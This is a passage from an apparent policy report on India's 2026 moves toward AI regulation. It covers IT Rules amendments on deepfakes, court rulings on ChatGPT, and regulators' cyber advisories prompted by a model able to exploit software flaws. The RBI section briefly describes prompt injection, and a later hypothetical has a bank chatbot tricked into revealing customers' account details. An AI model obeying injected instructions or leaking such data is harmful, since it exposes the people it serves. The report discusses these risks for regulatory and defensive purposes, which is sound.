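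In November 2026 the government was in early talks about a larger change. A senior official told Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) that a network that uses algorithms to rank or promote posts is no longer just a pipeline. The government might therefore withdraw the blanket protection from such networks and keep it for peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content. MeitY could not do this by changing the IT Rules, because Parliament wrote the protection into the act.

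### The draft Second Amendment Rules

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the February rules took effect, MeitY released the draft Second Amendment Rules to extend them. It released a revised version on 21 April and accepted comments until 7 May. The proposal would require a label on AI-made content to stay clearly visible throughout a video, so a notice in the first few seconds would no longer be enough.

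The more controversial proposal would require platforms to comply with MeitY's advisories, clarifications, standard operating procedures and codes of practice, or risk losing their safe harbour. ThePrint reported that MeitY had issued such documents before, but that no rule tied compliance to safe harbour, so platforms could delay or contest them without consequence. When the March 2024 advisory demanded that platforms seek permission, for example, a platform could wait for MeitY to drop the demand. Under the draft rule, a platform that waited could have lost its safe harbour.

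MeitY has since used advisories for different purposes. In October 2026, during street protests, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). That request could lead platforms to remove lawful criticism of the government. In December, MeitY asked platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affected their posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This gives users information they need to challenge a removal. The draft rule would give both requests the same force.

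The draft would also require platforms to keep some data for longer if another law required it. It would extend the broadcasting ministry's powers over news publishers, which include blocking content in an emergency, to news and current affairs that ordinary users post. AZB & Partners says the draft as a whole would significantly expand platforms' duties and government oversight.

Digital rights groups objected to the draft. SFLC.in, an Indian digital freedoms organisation, asked MeitY to withdraw all of it because it could weaken the constitutional right to free speech. The Global Network Initiative, an international free expression and privacy group, questioned MeitY's description of the changes as clarificatory and procedural. It warned in *GNI Raises Concerns Over India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that the changes would increase the government's influence over what platforms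 remove.

Mondaq's *Tech Ticker Edition 76* raised a narrower legal objection. Section 79 lets the government prescribe guidelines for intermediaries, but under conditions that include putting them before Parliament, and advisories do not go through that procedure. If the draft rule made every advisory binding, the ministry could avoid the procedure each time it issued one. The draft would also require each advisory to state its legal basis, which would make a bad one easier to challenge in court but would still give Parliament no part in the process.

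MeitY had not brought the draft into force by late August. The proposal on advisories had drawn some of the strongest criticism, but on 22 August a government official said the ministry might separate it from the rest of the draft and finalise it first, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

### Whether chatbots count as intermediaries

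The IT Rules bind intermediaries, so their effect on AI companies depends on whether a chatbot or image generator counts as an intermediary. In July 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of the Lok Sabha, put this question to the government. He also asked whether it would write separate rules for platforms that host other people's material and for systems that create their own.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that the IT Act is technology-neutral. Whether an AI system is an intermediary, and whether it has safe harbour, depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*. Prasada said the government was still consulting and that any new law would go through the usual legislative process, but he did not promise separate rules.

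Prasada's answer is defensible because one company can offer several services. A chatbot website works much like a social network when it stores a conversation that a user shares with friends, but its model also writes replies that no user supplied. Prasada did not say which function counts when a service combines them, so a company still cannot tell from his answer which duties it has.

IndiaMart, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court because ChatGPT left IndiaMart's links out of its answers but showed those of competitors. OpenAI said it had withheld the links because IndiaMart was on a United States government list of markets associated with intellectual property violations. On 20 May 2026 the court refused to order OpenAI to show them, since IndiaMart had no legal right to appear on another company's platform.

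The court also took the provisional view that ChatGPT is an *originator* under the IT Act, meaning someone who creates or sends an electronic message and is not an intermediary. It reasoned that a search engine works like a directory, pointing users to other people's pages, whereas ChatGPT generates new text, code and images. *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), by the Indian law firm JSA, stresses that the court left the final decision to the trial, after it has heard technical evidence.

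On the Calcutta court's reasoning, many AI generators would not be intermediaries. If later courts agree, OpenAI will have no safe harbour for ChatGPT's output, but it will also escape the February duties to block unlawful SGI and label the rest, because MeitY wrote those duties for intermediaries whose services help users create SGI. The court thought the IT Act inadequate for AI. It wanted liability divided between developers and users according to their control over the system, through legislation and "not only through Government Advisories".

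### A deepfake of a chief minister

Suppose a man in Pune uses a foreign video generator to make a clip in which his state's chief minister announces that all banks will close tomorrow. At 9 a.m. he posts it on a large social network. The rules then apply as follows:

1. **Making the clip.** If the generator's operator is an intermediary, it should have had technical measures to stop him, because the clip is false and likely to deceive. If the operator is an originator, this duty does not apply to it.
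2. **Posting it.** The network must ask him whether the clip is AI-made and check his answer before publishing. He lies, and the network's tools miss the fake. If those tools were reasonable, the network has not broken the rules.
3. **The chief minister's complaint.** At 10 a.m. her office complains to the network that the clip impersonates her. The network has until noon to remove it.
4. **An official order.** If a court order or an authorised officer's notice reaches the network at 10.30 a.m., the deadline under that order is 1.30 p.m. The noon deadline still applies to the complaint.
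5. **Copies.** After removing the clip under the official order, the network must use technical measures to find identical copies. A slightly edited version may escape this search. Other networks' deadlines start only when they receive complaints or orders of their own.
6. **The man who posted it.** The network can suspend his account and may have to identify him to the chief minister. The police can prosecute him under the criminal law on impersonation.
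7. **A missed deadline.** If the clip is still up in the afternoon, the network may lose its safe harbour. The chief minister could then try to sue it as well as the man, but the network does not automatically pay a fine.

A smaller social network would have the same deadlines for removing the clip but would not have to ask users for declarations.

The official who spoke to Business Standard in November described the law differently, saying that victims of most deepfakes must still go to the police or get a court order. He said the government would probably let them approach platforms directly. The February rules already let people complain directly to platforms about impersonation, with a two-hour limit. He may have meant that the procedure works poorly in practice, but that would be an enforcement problem, which a second right to complain would not solve.

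The company that trained the model may have no legal duty at any of these steps. If the man used a website to generate the clip, an Indian court could at least consider the operator's role, although a foreign operator may dispute the court's jurisdiction. If he had instead downloaded an *open-weight* model, which anyone can copy and run, and made the clip on his own computer, no online service could have refused his request or added metadata. The developer would have had no duty under the IT Rules to prevent, trace or report the clip.

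### Rules for financial firms

Financial regulators have their own powers over the firms they supervise, so they do not have to decide whether a firm is an intermediary under the IT Act.

The February 2025 regulations of SEBI, the securities regulator, make a firm responsible for its AI tools however little it uses them. The firm must protect investors' data, make sure its tools comply with the law, and answer to investors for the consequences of relying on a tool's output.

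SEBI's rules are clearer than the IT Rules about who is responsible, because a regulated firm sits between the model and the customer. If a small broker buys a stock-picking model from a foreign supplier and its clients lose money because the model was faulty, the broker cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier. It therefore has a strong reason to ask how the model was tested and to insist on a contract that lets it recover its losses. This puts indirect pressure on developers, though a broker may have little bargaining power against a large AI company.

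In June 2025 SEBI proposed more detailed requirements, under which firms would test models in a separate environment before using them, tell clients about the models' risks and limits, and check the data for bias. AZB & Partners listed this consultation paper as advisory in July 2026, so the binding requirements were still those in the 2025 regulations.

The RBI has moved more slowly towards binding rules for AI. In June 2026, ten months after its committee's report on AI in finance, it published draft guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a lender makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The draft was not binding, and even a final version would bind only firms the RBI supervises.

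### The courts

#### Copyright and training

The most closely watched Indian case on AI concerned copyright. In November 2024 the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles without permission to train ChatGPT. ANI also complained that ChatGPT repeated its work and attributed false statements to the agency. ANI asked for 20 million rupees in damages and an order to stop OpenAI from storing or reproducing ANI's material.

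OpenAI answered that copyright protects the way someone expresses facts, not the facts themselves, and that it had not used paywalled articles. It also disputed the court's jurisdiction, saying it had no offices in India and its servers were abroad.

On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restricted OpenAI until the end of the case. He accepted that storing ANI's articles during training fell within its right to control copies of its work, but took the provisional view that the fair dealing exception protected the storage, as Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains.

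ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers failed because ANI could not prove that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles word for word, and the articles it submitted had appeared after OpenAI trained the models. The judge also found no economic harm to ANI, because the two companies work in different sectors, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. That reasoning is open to question if readers start asking chatbots for the news instead of visiting the sites that buy ANI's reports.

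The ruling was better for developers than one would expect from the Guidelines committee's doubts about fair dealing. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, thought the judgment could become a basis for how Indian courts treat such disputes. But the suit continues, and the judge recorded that his provisional findings do not affect its outcome.

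#### Deepfakes and the courts' own use of AI

Courts have also acted against deepfakes under older law. The Delhi and Bombay High Courts received a flurry of cases from people whose faces or voices others had imitated with AI, according to Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information*. The claimants relied on *personality rights*, which let people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. The cases involved false endorsements and merchandise sales, among other things.

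These cases show that a court can help the victim of a deepfake without an AI law. Since February, a platform that receives a court order to remove unlawful content has had three hours to comply. But a lawsuit costs money and takes time, so it suits a film star with a valuable name to protect better than a student whose classmates have made a fake video of her. The student would do better to use the two-hour complaint procedure.

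A trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four judgments that an AI system had invented. In June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft regulations for all courts and tribunals that would forbid using AI to decide cases, pass sentences or score defendants for bail. They would also require impact assessments, testing in a controlled environment, annual audits and incident databases for court AI systems. India's rules for private companies do not impose some of these duties on the developers of the most capable models.

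### What these rules do not cover

The binding rules in force in 2026 left several gaps:

- **Testing before release.** No rule requires a developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before offering it in India. SEBI's 2025 proposal on testing concerns financial firms, and the Supreme Court's draft concerns courts.
- **Reporting incidents.** Companies must report cyberattacks to CERT-In, and the DPDP Act's duty to report data breaches takes effect by May 2027. No general rule makes a developer report other serious failures, such as a medical model that gives dangerous advice.
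- **Liability of developers.** No act sets out when a developer is liable for harm that its model causes, or how it shares that liability with the company that uses the model. Victims must rely on general laws such as those on negligence and consumer protection.
- **Written output.** The SGI rules cover sound, pictures and video. A chatbot's false statement that someone is a criminal may be defamatory, but it does not need an SGI label.
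- **Models that people run themselves.** The labelling and blocking duties apply to intermediaries. They do not reach a developer that publishes a model for others to download, unless it also provides a service that counts as an intermediary.
- **Decisions outside finance.** SEBI's rules do not cover employers, schools or hospitals. These organisations must obey general law, but no comparable AI rule makes them answerable for every tool they use.
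- **AI agents and loss of control.** No rule requires human supervision of an AI agent or a reliable way to shut it down.
- **Supervision of developers.** No Indian regulator has a general power to inspect a frontier model or order its developer to correct a dangerous fault before it causes harm.

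## Officials begin to speak of a new law, April to September 2026

Months before Vaishnaw's October statements, officials had begun to move away from the position that existing law was enough. In April 2026 the government set up AIGEG and asked it, among other things, to look for gaps in the law. That spring, regulators told banks, brokers and other organisations to prepare for AI models that could find and exploit software flaws. By July the IT secretary was saying the time for separate legislation had probably come.

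Some signs came before April. At the AI Impact Summit on 20 February, Vaishnaw said the country needed "a new legal framework for cybersecurity", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). On 30 March a parliamentary committee chaired by Nishikant Dubey presented a report on AI in fields from finance to defence, summarised in PRS Legislative Research's *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (2026). The committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). The government does not have to follow such recommendations.

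### AIGEG and its expert committee

MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April. Vaishnaw chairs it and Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, is vice-chair. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists the other members, who include the Principal Scientific Adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the senior civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

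Vaishnaw chairs the body that assesses whether India needs an AI law, and he is also the minister who would have to take any such bill to Parliament.

AIGEG coordinates AI policy between ministries, studies the effect of AI on jobs, and sorts uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer. Its mandate also covers identifying regulatory gaps and evaluating "the need for legal amendments", according to Khaitan & Co. The word "amendments" fits the Guidelines committee's preference for changing existing acts over writing a new one.

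No sector regulator has a seat on AIGEG. Nadkarni notes that the absence of the RBI, SEBI, the Data Protection Board and others led people to question how comprehensive the arrangement was. The government answers in IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* that regulators keep their roles in their own fields while AIGEG aligns policy across them. That is workable, but it leaves the bodies with the most experience of binding AI rules outside the group.

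A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises AIGEG, including on "regulatory measures", according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, chairs it. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the Guidelines committee, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The industry bodies Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology also have representatives on it. Nadkarni mentions no consumer or digital rights group among the members.

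By the end of April, officials were describing plans that went beyond amendments. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework for companies that develop language models and chatbots. It would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, wherever it was based, and would include both regulatory sandboxes and limits on what AI products may do. One official said that India had rules for internet companies but that AI presented "a different set of challenges".

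The officials were unnamed, and "legal framework" could mean an act, new rules or both. Their description is still informative because it shifts the focus from intermediaries, as in the IT Rules, to developers.

### Claude Mythos and the regulators' response

In April the American company Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Business Today's *What will Sebi's new taskforce on AI do?* (2026), the alarm over the model came from claims that it could find and exploit flaws in old software on a massive scale.

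Some of these flaws are *zero-days*, which the software's maker does not know about and so has no repair, or patch, for. Finding and exploiting one has usually taken a skilled person a long time. If a model can do this quickly and with little expert help, criminals can attack systems that were previously not worth the effort. They can also exploit a newly published flaw before their victims have installed the patch. A bank that runs decades-old software and tests every change for weeks is vulnerable to such attacks. The same model can help the bank defend itself if the bank can use it before attackers do.

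On 23 April, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, chaired a meeting on the risks of Mythos, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* (2026). She urged banks to secure their systems and report suspicious incidents promptly. The financial regulators and CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, then issued their own instructions.

#### The Reserve Bank

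The RBI sent an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and another to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) goes through both clause by clause. In the part on attackers who use AI, the RBI advises banks to plan as if an intruder were already inside the network, and to verify users and devices continuously instead of trusting whatever is inside. It also advises them to patch critical systems faster, keep an inventory of the components in their software, rehearse attacks, and train staff to recognise deepfake impersonation.

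The other part deals with the banks' own AI. Each system needs a named owner, and each important one needs logs that investigators can use. Banks should also guard against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The RBI wants banks to treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a "privileged" user. The agent would have only the access its task requires, need approval for certain actions, and leave a complete record.

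In early June the RBI gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to submit a gap assessment, which compares a firm's existing defences with the ones it needs, and a dated plan for closing the gaps. The firm's board had to approve the assessment, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*. This requirement made the advisories harder to ignore.

The RBI's draft guidance on model risk followed on 24 June. Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that the draft would require lenders to have a board-approved framework and an inventory covering all their models, and to restrict, repair or withdraw any model whose risks were excessive.

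On 30 June the RBI published a survey of the financial system's preparedness. In the survey, AI-enabled attacks ranked as the most important near-term cyber threat, according to Outlook Business's *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge*. Institutions were already good at testing their systems for weaknesses, but needed to do more to train their staff.

#### SEBI and the insurance regulator

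On 5 May, SEBI issued a circular to stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and other firms, *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection*, and mentioned Mythos in its subject line. SEBI also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai (*suraksha* is Hindi for security), in which exchanges and other firms would share intelligence about threats and coordinate repairs.

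SEBI asked firms to install patches immediately and to use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. It also asked them to list every interface that other programs use to connect to their systems, and to accept connections only from an approved list. Monitoring teams should examine even low-priority alerts, as AZB & Partners note, and risk assessments should include a scenario based on the capabilities of AI models.

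Lawyers and advisers differ on whether the circular is binding. TaxGuru (2026) writes that it "mandates" these steps, while AZB & Partners list it as advisory. The difference may be small for some firms, since SEBI's existing cybersecurity framework already required the audits the circular calls for.

The insurance regulator told insurers to review their defences at once and to report by 22 May on what they had done.

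#### CERT-In's blueprint

CERT-In wrote for organisations of every kind. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, sets out a 60-day programme and, most strikingly, a timetable for repairs:

| Flaw | Suggested time to patch it or limit the danger |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internet-facing and vital systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
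| Critical, and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, and it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation has other documented safeguards |
| Critical, on valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk |

If no patch exists, the organisation should isolate the system, restrict access to it or switch off the affected feature.

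CERT-In calls these times "indicative", and an organisation that misses one does not break the law. A large bank with engineers on duty all night might meet the 12-hour limit, but a district hospital probably could not, and a hurried patch can itself take a system down. CERT-In allows for this by accepting other ways to limit the danger. Organisations must still report cyber incidents within six hours, as CERT-In reminds them, because that duty comes from its existing directions and not from the blueprint.

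In the blueprint, CERT-In also recommends that organisations define what an AI agent may do, monitor it continuously and have a way to override it or shut it down in an emergency.

Nearly all these measures applied to organisations that might be attacked or that use AI. The RBI could require a bank to account for its defences in less than a month, but it had no comparable power over Anthropic.

### Access to restricted models

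Restricting access to a dangerous model protects everyone from some attackers, but it also limits who can use the model for defence. By June, Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos models to more than 15 countries, including India, according to Outlook Business.

In June, banks were weighing two problems with access. Letting a foreign company's model search a bank's software for flaws may reveal how its systems are built, and Indian rules require some data to stay in the country. Banks wanted to benefit from the strongest models without becoming more dependent on the companies that supply them, or more exposed to those companies.

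Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the VivaTech conference in Paris on 18 June that for India "AI means all inclusive", and called for democratising the technology. In a July column, Nadkarni wrote that these words carried extra weight because of recent geopolitical developments around access to AI models. But Modi had used the same framing at the summit in February, before Anthropic announced the restrictions on Mythos.

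An AI law would do little to improve India's access to AI models. Parliament can set conditions for models that companies offer in India, but it cannot easily make an American developer offer one, and heavy conditions might discourage the developer from doing so. Access depends more on diplomacy and on India's own models.

### The statements of June and July

Vaishnaw was the first senior official to say publicly that India needed a new law for AI. He told the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) in an interview that the government had done certain things under the IT Act, but that AI was "very different from the world when the IT Act was enacted in 2000". exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* carried the remarks on 10 June, though Nadkarni dates the interview to 11 June. Less than six months earlier, Prasada had told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need such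 a law at that stage.

Vaishnaw did not describe the law or give a timetable. He said the government was talking to industry and wanted to balance innovation with regulation. Nadkarni pointed out that the new provisions might become part of a long-planned revision of the IT Act rather than a separate AI act.

Krishnan was more specific on 3 July, when he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer. The newspaper's headline left out "probably". Krishnan said he and Vaishnaw had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and that "the time is getting right".

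*Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) covers the same remarks and gives Krishnan's reasons more fully. He was speaking at a cybersecurity event held by the Confederation of Indian Industry. He said existing law had coped with the initial concerns in AI and cybersecurity because the government could make new rules under older acts, but that it might now need to go further. He also talked about foreign VPN providers that avoid registering in India, and about three Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Neither problem depends on AI, but both involve companies abroad whose products affect systems in India.

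Six days later, on 9 July, Krishnan said the government would begin discussions with different groups and start drafting AI regulation, according to an August column by Nadkarni. This was the first reported commitment to start drafting. It was still open whether the result would be an act, how much it would cover and how it would relate to existing law.

On 19 July the news agency IANS reported on an interview Krishnan gave to the television channel NDTV Profit. He said the United States had been the loudest voice against regulating AI, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also reports him as saying that India had exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative in which governments discuss AI infrastructure and access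 to computing power.

The American example is good evidence that governments were becoming more willing to intervene, but weaker support for a broad Indian law. Controls on who may use a few very capable models are much narrower than rules for hiring tools, chatbots and deepfakes, and a country can adopt those controls without the broader rules. Krishnan wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules" and warned that a framework able to keep pace with the technology would "take some time". IANS said India did not intend to copy the EU's comprehensive AI Act or the lighter approach that the United States had first taken.

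Three days later, The Indian Express reported that MeitY was examining a standalone statute. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), a briefing for civil service candidates, summarises the report. The ministry had reportedly asked its cyber laws division to analyse gaps in the IT Act. The questions under study included how much autonomy AI agents should have, who is liable for a model's output, and whether people must consent to synthetic copies of their face or voice. MeitY published no draft.

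### Parliament and the quiet months

Ministers did not announce a bill in Parliament's Monsoon Session, which ran from 20 July to 13 August. When a member asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, Prasada based his answer on the existing IT Act and said consultation was continuing. He was less definite than in December but still did not commit the government to a law.

The government also told Parliament how it was promoting AI. It was supporting 13 projects on responsible AI, in areas such as reducing bias and detecting deepfakes, and had identified proposals for 20 Indian language models, 12 large and eight small. It had approved 9.3 million hours of graphics processor time for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni.

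In August officials mostly talked about subjects other than a new AI law. On the 14th Krishnan told start-ups in Bengaluru that the government would not extend the deadlines for complying with the DPDP Act, although they had raised concerns, including about the use of personal data to train AI. In his Independence Day speech the next day, Modi named AI among the fields in which India should innovate and promised AI training for 10 million young people. At the end of the month a senior SEBI official told company directors that they should know why their company used AI, where people had to review its output, and who was accountable when it went wrong.

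A September column by Nadkarni covers these events but reports no new official statement on an AI law. It cites a survey by the software company Autodesk in which half of the Indian organisations named regulatory uncertainty as the biggest barrier to using AI more widely.

### Why the position changed

Officials gave public reasons for a new law. Vaishnaw said the IT Act came from a different era. Krishnan said that rules under existing acts might not be able to handle new threats, and that opinion abroad had shifted. The unnamed official in April wanted AI companies to be accountable under Indian law.

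The age of the IT Act doesn't explain why officials changed their minds in 2026, though it does explain why a new law might be useful. The act was already old in November 2025, when the Guidelines committee found that it fitted chatbots badly but still concluded that amendments would be enough.

Mythos fits the timing better. Sitharaman and SEBI both named it, and by June regulators were discussing such models among themselves, according to RBI deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman. Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that the time for a law had probably come, and he later cited American controls on frontier models. But in their reported remarks, neither he nor Vaishnaw gave Mythos as a reason for a law. The parliamentary committee had already asked for one in March, so Mythos probably sped up a change that had already begun. The questions that MeitY was reportedly studying in July also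 went well beyond hacking.

It may also have shown officials how little power they had over developers. That would explain why they moved from amendments towards a separate law, but this is an inference from what the regulators did, and no official gave this reason.

Nadkarni read Krishnan's July statements as a sign that the government was testing whether laws written without AI in mind could deal with AI's particular risks. The Guidelines allowed for such a reassessment, so Krishnan could say that existing law had been adequate but might no longer be.

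His claim that existing law had coped with deepfakes was harder to defend. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-made material that falsely linked the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to alleged impropriety over ethanol-blended fuel. The judges asked why platforms could not deal with clearly abusive content without a court order. On 2 September they had to direct X to comply. An ordinary victim could expect more difficulty getting such material removed than a cabinet minister who needed two court orders. When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on 8 October, he made deepfakes a major focus, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

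## The October 2026 statements by Vaishnaw and Sood

Vaishnaw announced the government's change of position in two speeches. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month, and on 23 October he said a law was now needed because of the risks of AI. In his reported remarks he did not explain how he had measured those risks or what the law would require. Most of his other points were compatible with the AI Governance Guidelines.

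### The speech of 8 October

Vaishnaw was speaking at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said, according to The New Indian Express. He said the paper's most important subject would be safety in the use of AI. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) gives the deadline as 30 days, which means 7 November.

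The words "I'll request" suggest that MeitY had not finished the paper and perhaps had not begun it, although Krishnan had said in July that the ministry would start looking at AI regulation. A month was not long for a paper on so many subjects. Vaishnaw said the paper would cover:

- safety, including cybersecurity
- deepfakes
- harm to users, including psychological disorders
- skills
- inclusion, so that no section of society falls behind as AI spreads.

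Vaishnaw spoke most about deepfakes, which he called a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". He said their quality was improving quickly and that people who believed them were "lured into doing wrong things". The February amendment to the IT Rules already requires platforms to label realistic AI-made content and remove unlawful fakes within hours. Vaishnaw did not say what a new law would add to those duties.

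Psychological harm was a newer subject. Vaishnaw linked AI to certain psychological disorders and indicated that the consultation would examine them, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. Existing AI rules hardly address this problem. The February rules cover only sound, pictures and video, but a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends does so mostly in writing. It also doesn't deceive anyone about a real person or event.

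Skills and inclusion are unusual subjects for a paper on regulation, because a law can punish a company for releasing a dangerous product, but retraining call-centre workers takes money, teachers and courses. Including these subjects suggests that Vaishnaw wanted the paper to cover broad policy as well as possible legal duties.

According to The New Indian Express, he also said that "AI and other technologies cannot be regulated by law alone" and called for a "techno-legal solution". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) adds that he wanted to bring stakeholders on board.

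#### Industry's responsibility

Vaishnaw assigned most of the responsibility for these risks to industry. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that industry "has to take the primary responsibility". The Free Press Journal's version is "the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry". He may have made the point twice. Either version could mean at least two things.

He may have meant that companies should act first, because they build the systems and can change them. The Guidelines already took that view, and companies could follow it voluntarily. Or he may have meant that companies should be legally liable when their systems cause harm, which would need binding law.

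The word "industry" also covers several kinds of company. Free Press Journal took Vaishnaw to mean businesses that develop AI as well as those that deploy it. He did not say how a law would divide responsibility between them, which is one of the hardest questions in drafting one. If a bank's website chatbot runs on an American developer's model, for example, a criminal might trick it into revealing customers' account details. The developer could have made the model harder to trick, the bank could have given it less access, and the firm that connected the model to the bank's systems could have tested the result.

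#### Chips and government contracts

In the same speech, Vaishnaw announced measures to promote AI. The government planned to buy computing capacity under a five-year supply agreement. He estimated demand at 10,000 graphics processors, and the first tender was for 5,000. India was also exploring its own designs for chips that run AI models after training, according to Aryan.

The government will buy AI services through *empanelment*. It will first select a group of companies and start-ups, and only they will be able to bid for AI projects in government departments. Aryan describes this as a way to ensure that departments use AI safely and for defined purposes. Empanelment could give the government some control over AI companies without an act, because a company that refused its safety conditions would lose the chance to bid. It would not give the government this control over companies that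 sell only to private customers.

### The speech of 23 October

Fifteen days later, Vaishnaw spoke at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. According to Hindustan Times, he said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that the government should come up with a law. The fullest account is EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which mostly paraphrases him.

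The consultation would gather views from citizens, industry and others. Vaishnaw named banking, finance, insurance, manufacturing and services as sectors that were adopting AI rapidly, but he did not set out any duties for them. Financial firms already answer to the RBI, SEBI or the insurance regulator for how they use AI, while manufacturers have no comparable AI regulator, so a new law could make a bigger difference to them.

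#### Shared principles for evaluating AI

Vaishnaw urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. In 2023 the government had also proposed working with other countries, but on drafting a law.

Shared principles could help India use tests done elsewhere, including tests of foreign models that Indian experts have little access to. If each country tests a model differently, its developer has to repeat the work, and regulators cannot easily compare the results.

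Principles would not oblige a developer to have a model tested, publish the result or hold back a model that failed. That would take a national law or a binding agreement. An agreement between three or four countries would also leave out most governments, which fits poorly with Modi's statement in June that for India AI means "all inclusive". But a small group could probably agree sooner, and other countries could adopt its principles later.

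#### Human oversight

Vaishnaw also said that human oversight should cover AI systems and how people use them. Oversight can take different forms. A doctor may check every scan a model has marked as healthy before telling the patient. A bank may let a model decide on small loans but have staff review a sample each week. An engineer may let a system run by itself and step in only when an alarm sounds.

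A bill would have to say which form of human oversight each use of AI requires, and Vaishnaw did not discuss this. Requiring a person to approve every output would make spam filters and high-speed trading systems useless, because nobody can keep up with them. But if the law required only that somebody be able to switch a system off, it would do little for an applicant whom a hiring tool had wrongly rejected.

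#### From "within a month" to "coming weeks"

By 23 October, fifteen days before the original deadline of 7 November, Vaishnaw was no longer giving a date. He said the paper would come in the "coming weeks", which could still have meant 7 November, so he had not openly postponed it.

The next day the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that the government was preparing to start consultations on legislation in the coming weeks. Its headline, which means "A law soon to control artificial intelligence", was among those that made a law sound closer than it was. A consultation can lead to a bill, but the government may also change or drop its plans after reading the responses.

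### The weight of Sood's words

Sood's statement that the government was preparing a dedicated AI law matters partly because his office had argued for a different approach. On 22 December 2025 he told a roundtable in New Delhi that India was ready to adopt a techno-legal approach to AI governance, as Lokmat Times (2025) reported. He asked participants to consider "all plausible ways" of creating such a framework.

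His office had organised the roundtable with the Centre for Responsible AI and the think tank iSPIRT. Experts there called for standard frameworks and "compliance-by-design", according to Free Press Journal's *'India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance'* (2025). A month later his office published its white paper, which relied on existing laws and did not propose a separate AI act.

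Sood's statement therefore carries more weight than it would from someone who had always wanted an AI law. As a member of AIGEG, he is also well placed to know the government's plans. But Vaishnaw chairs that group, and MeitY would draft the bill. Sood's office is more likely to influence the technical parts of a law, such as what records an AI system must keep and how a regulator could check them, than to decide whether a bill reaches Parliament.

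### What the threshold might be

In his reported remarks, Vaishnaw gave no criterion for the threshold, such as a model's test score, a number of incidents or a sum of money lost. EconoTimes also notes that he did not say what prompted the change of position.

The word could refer to several things, and each would favour a different kind of law:

- The abilities of AI models may have become too dangerous. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is an example. The obvious response would be to make developers test their most capable models before release.
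- AI may already have caused too much harm. The evidence would be cases, such as the number of people who lost money to cloned voices. A law might then concentrate on compensation, faster removal of content and punishment.
- Too many people may now depend on AI. Even a reliable lending model can wrongly reject thousands of applicants if every bank uses it. This would favour duties on the organisations that use AI.
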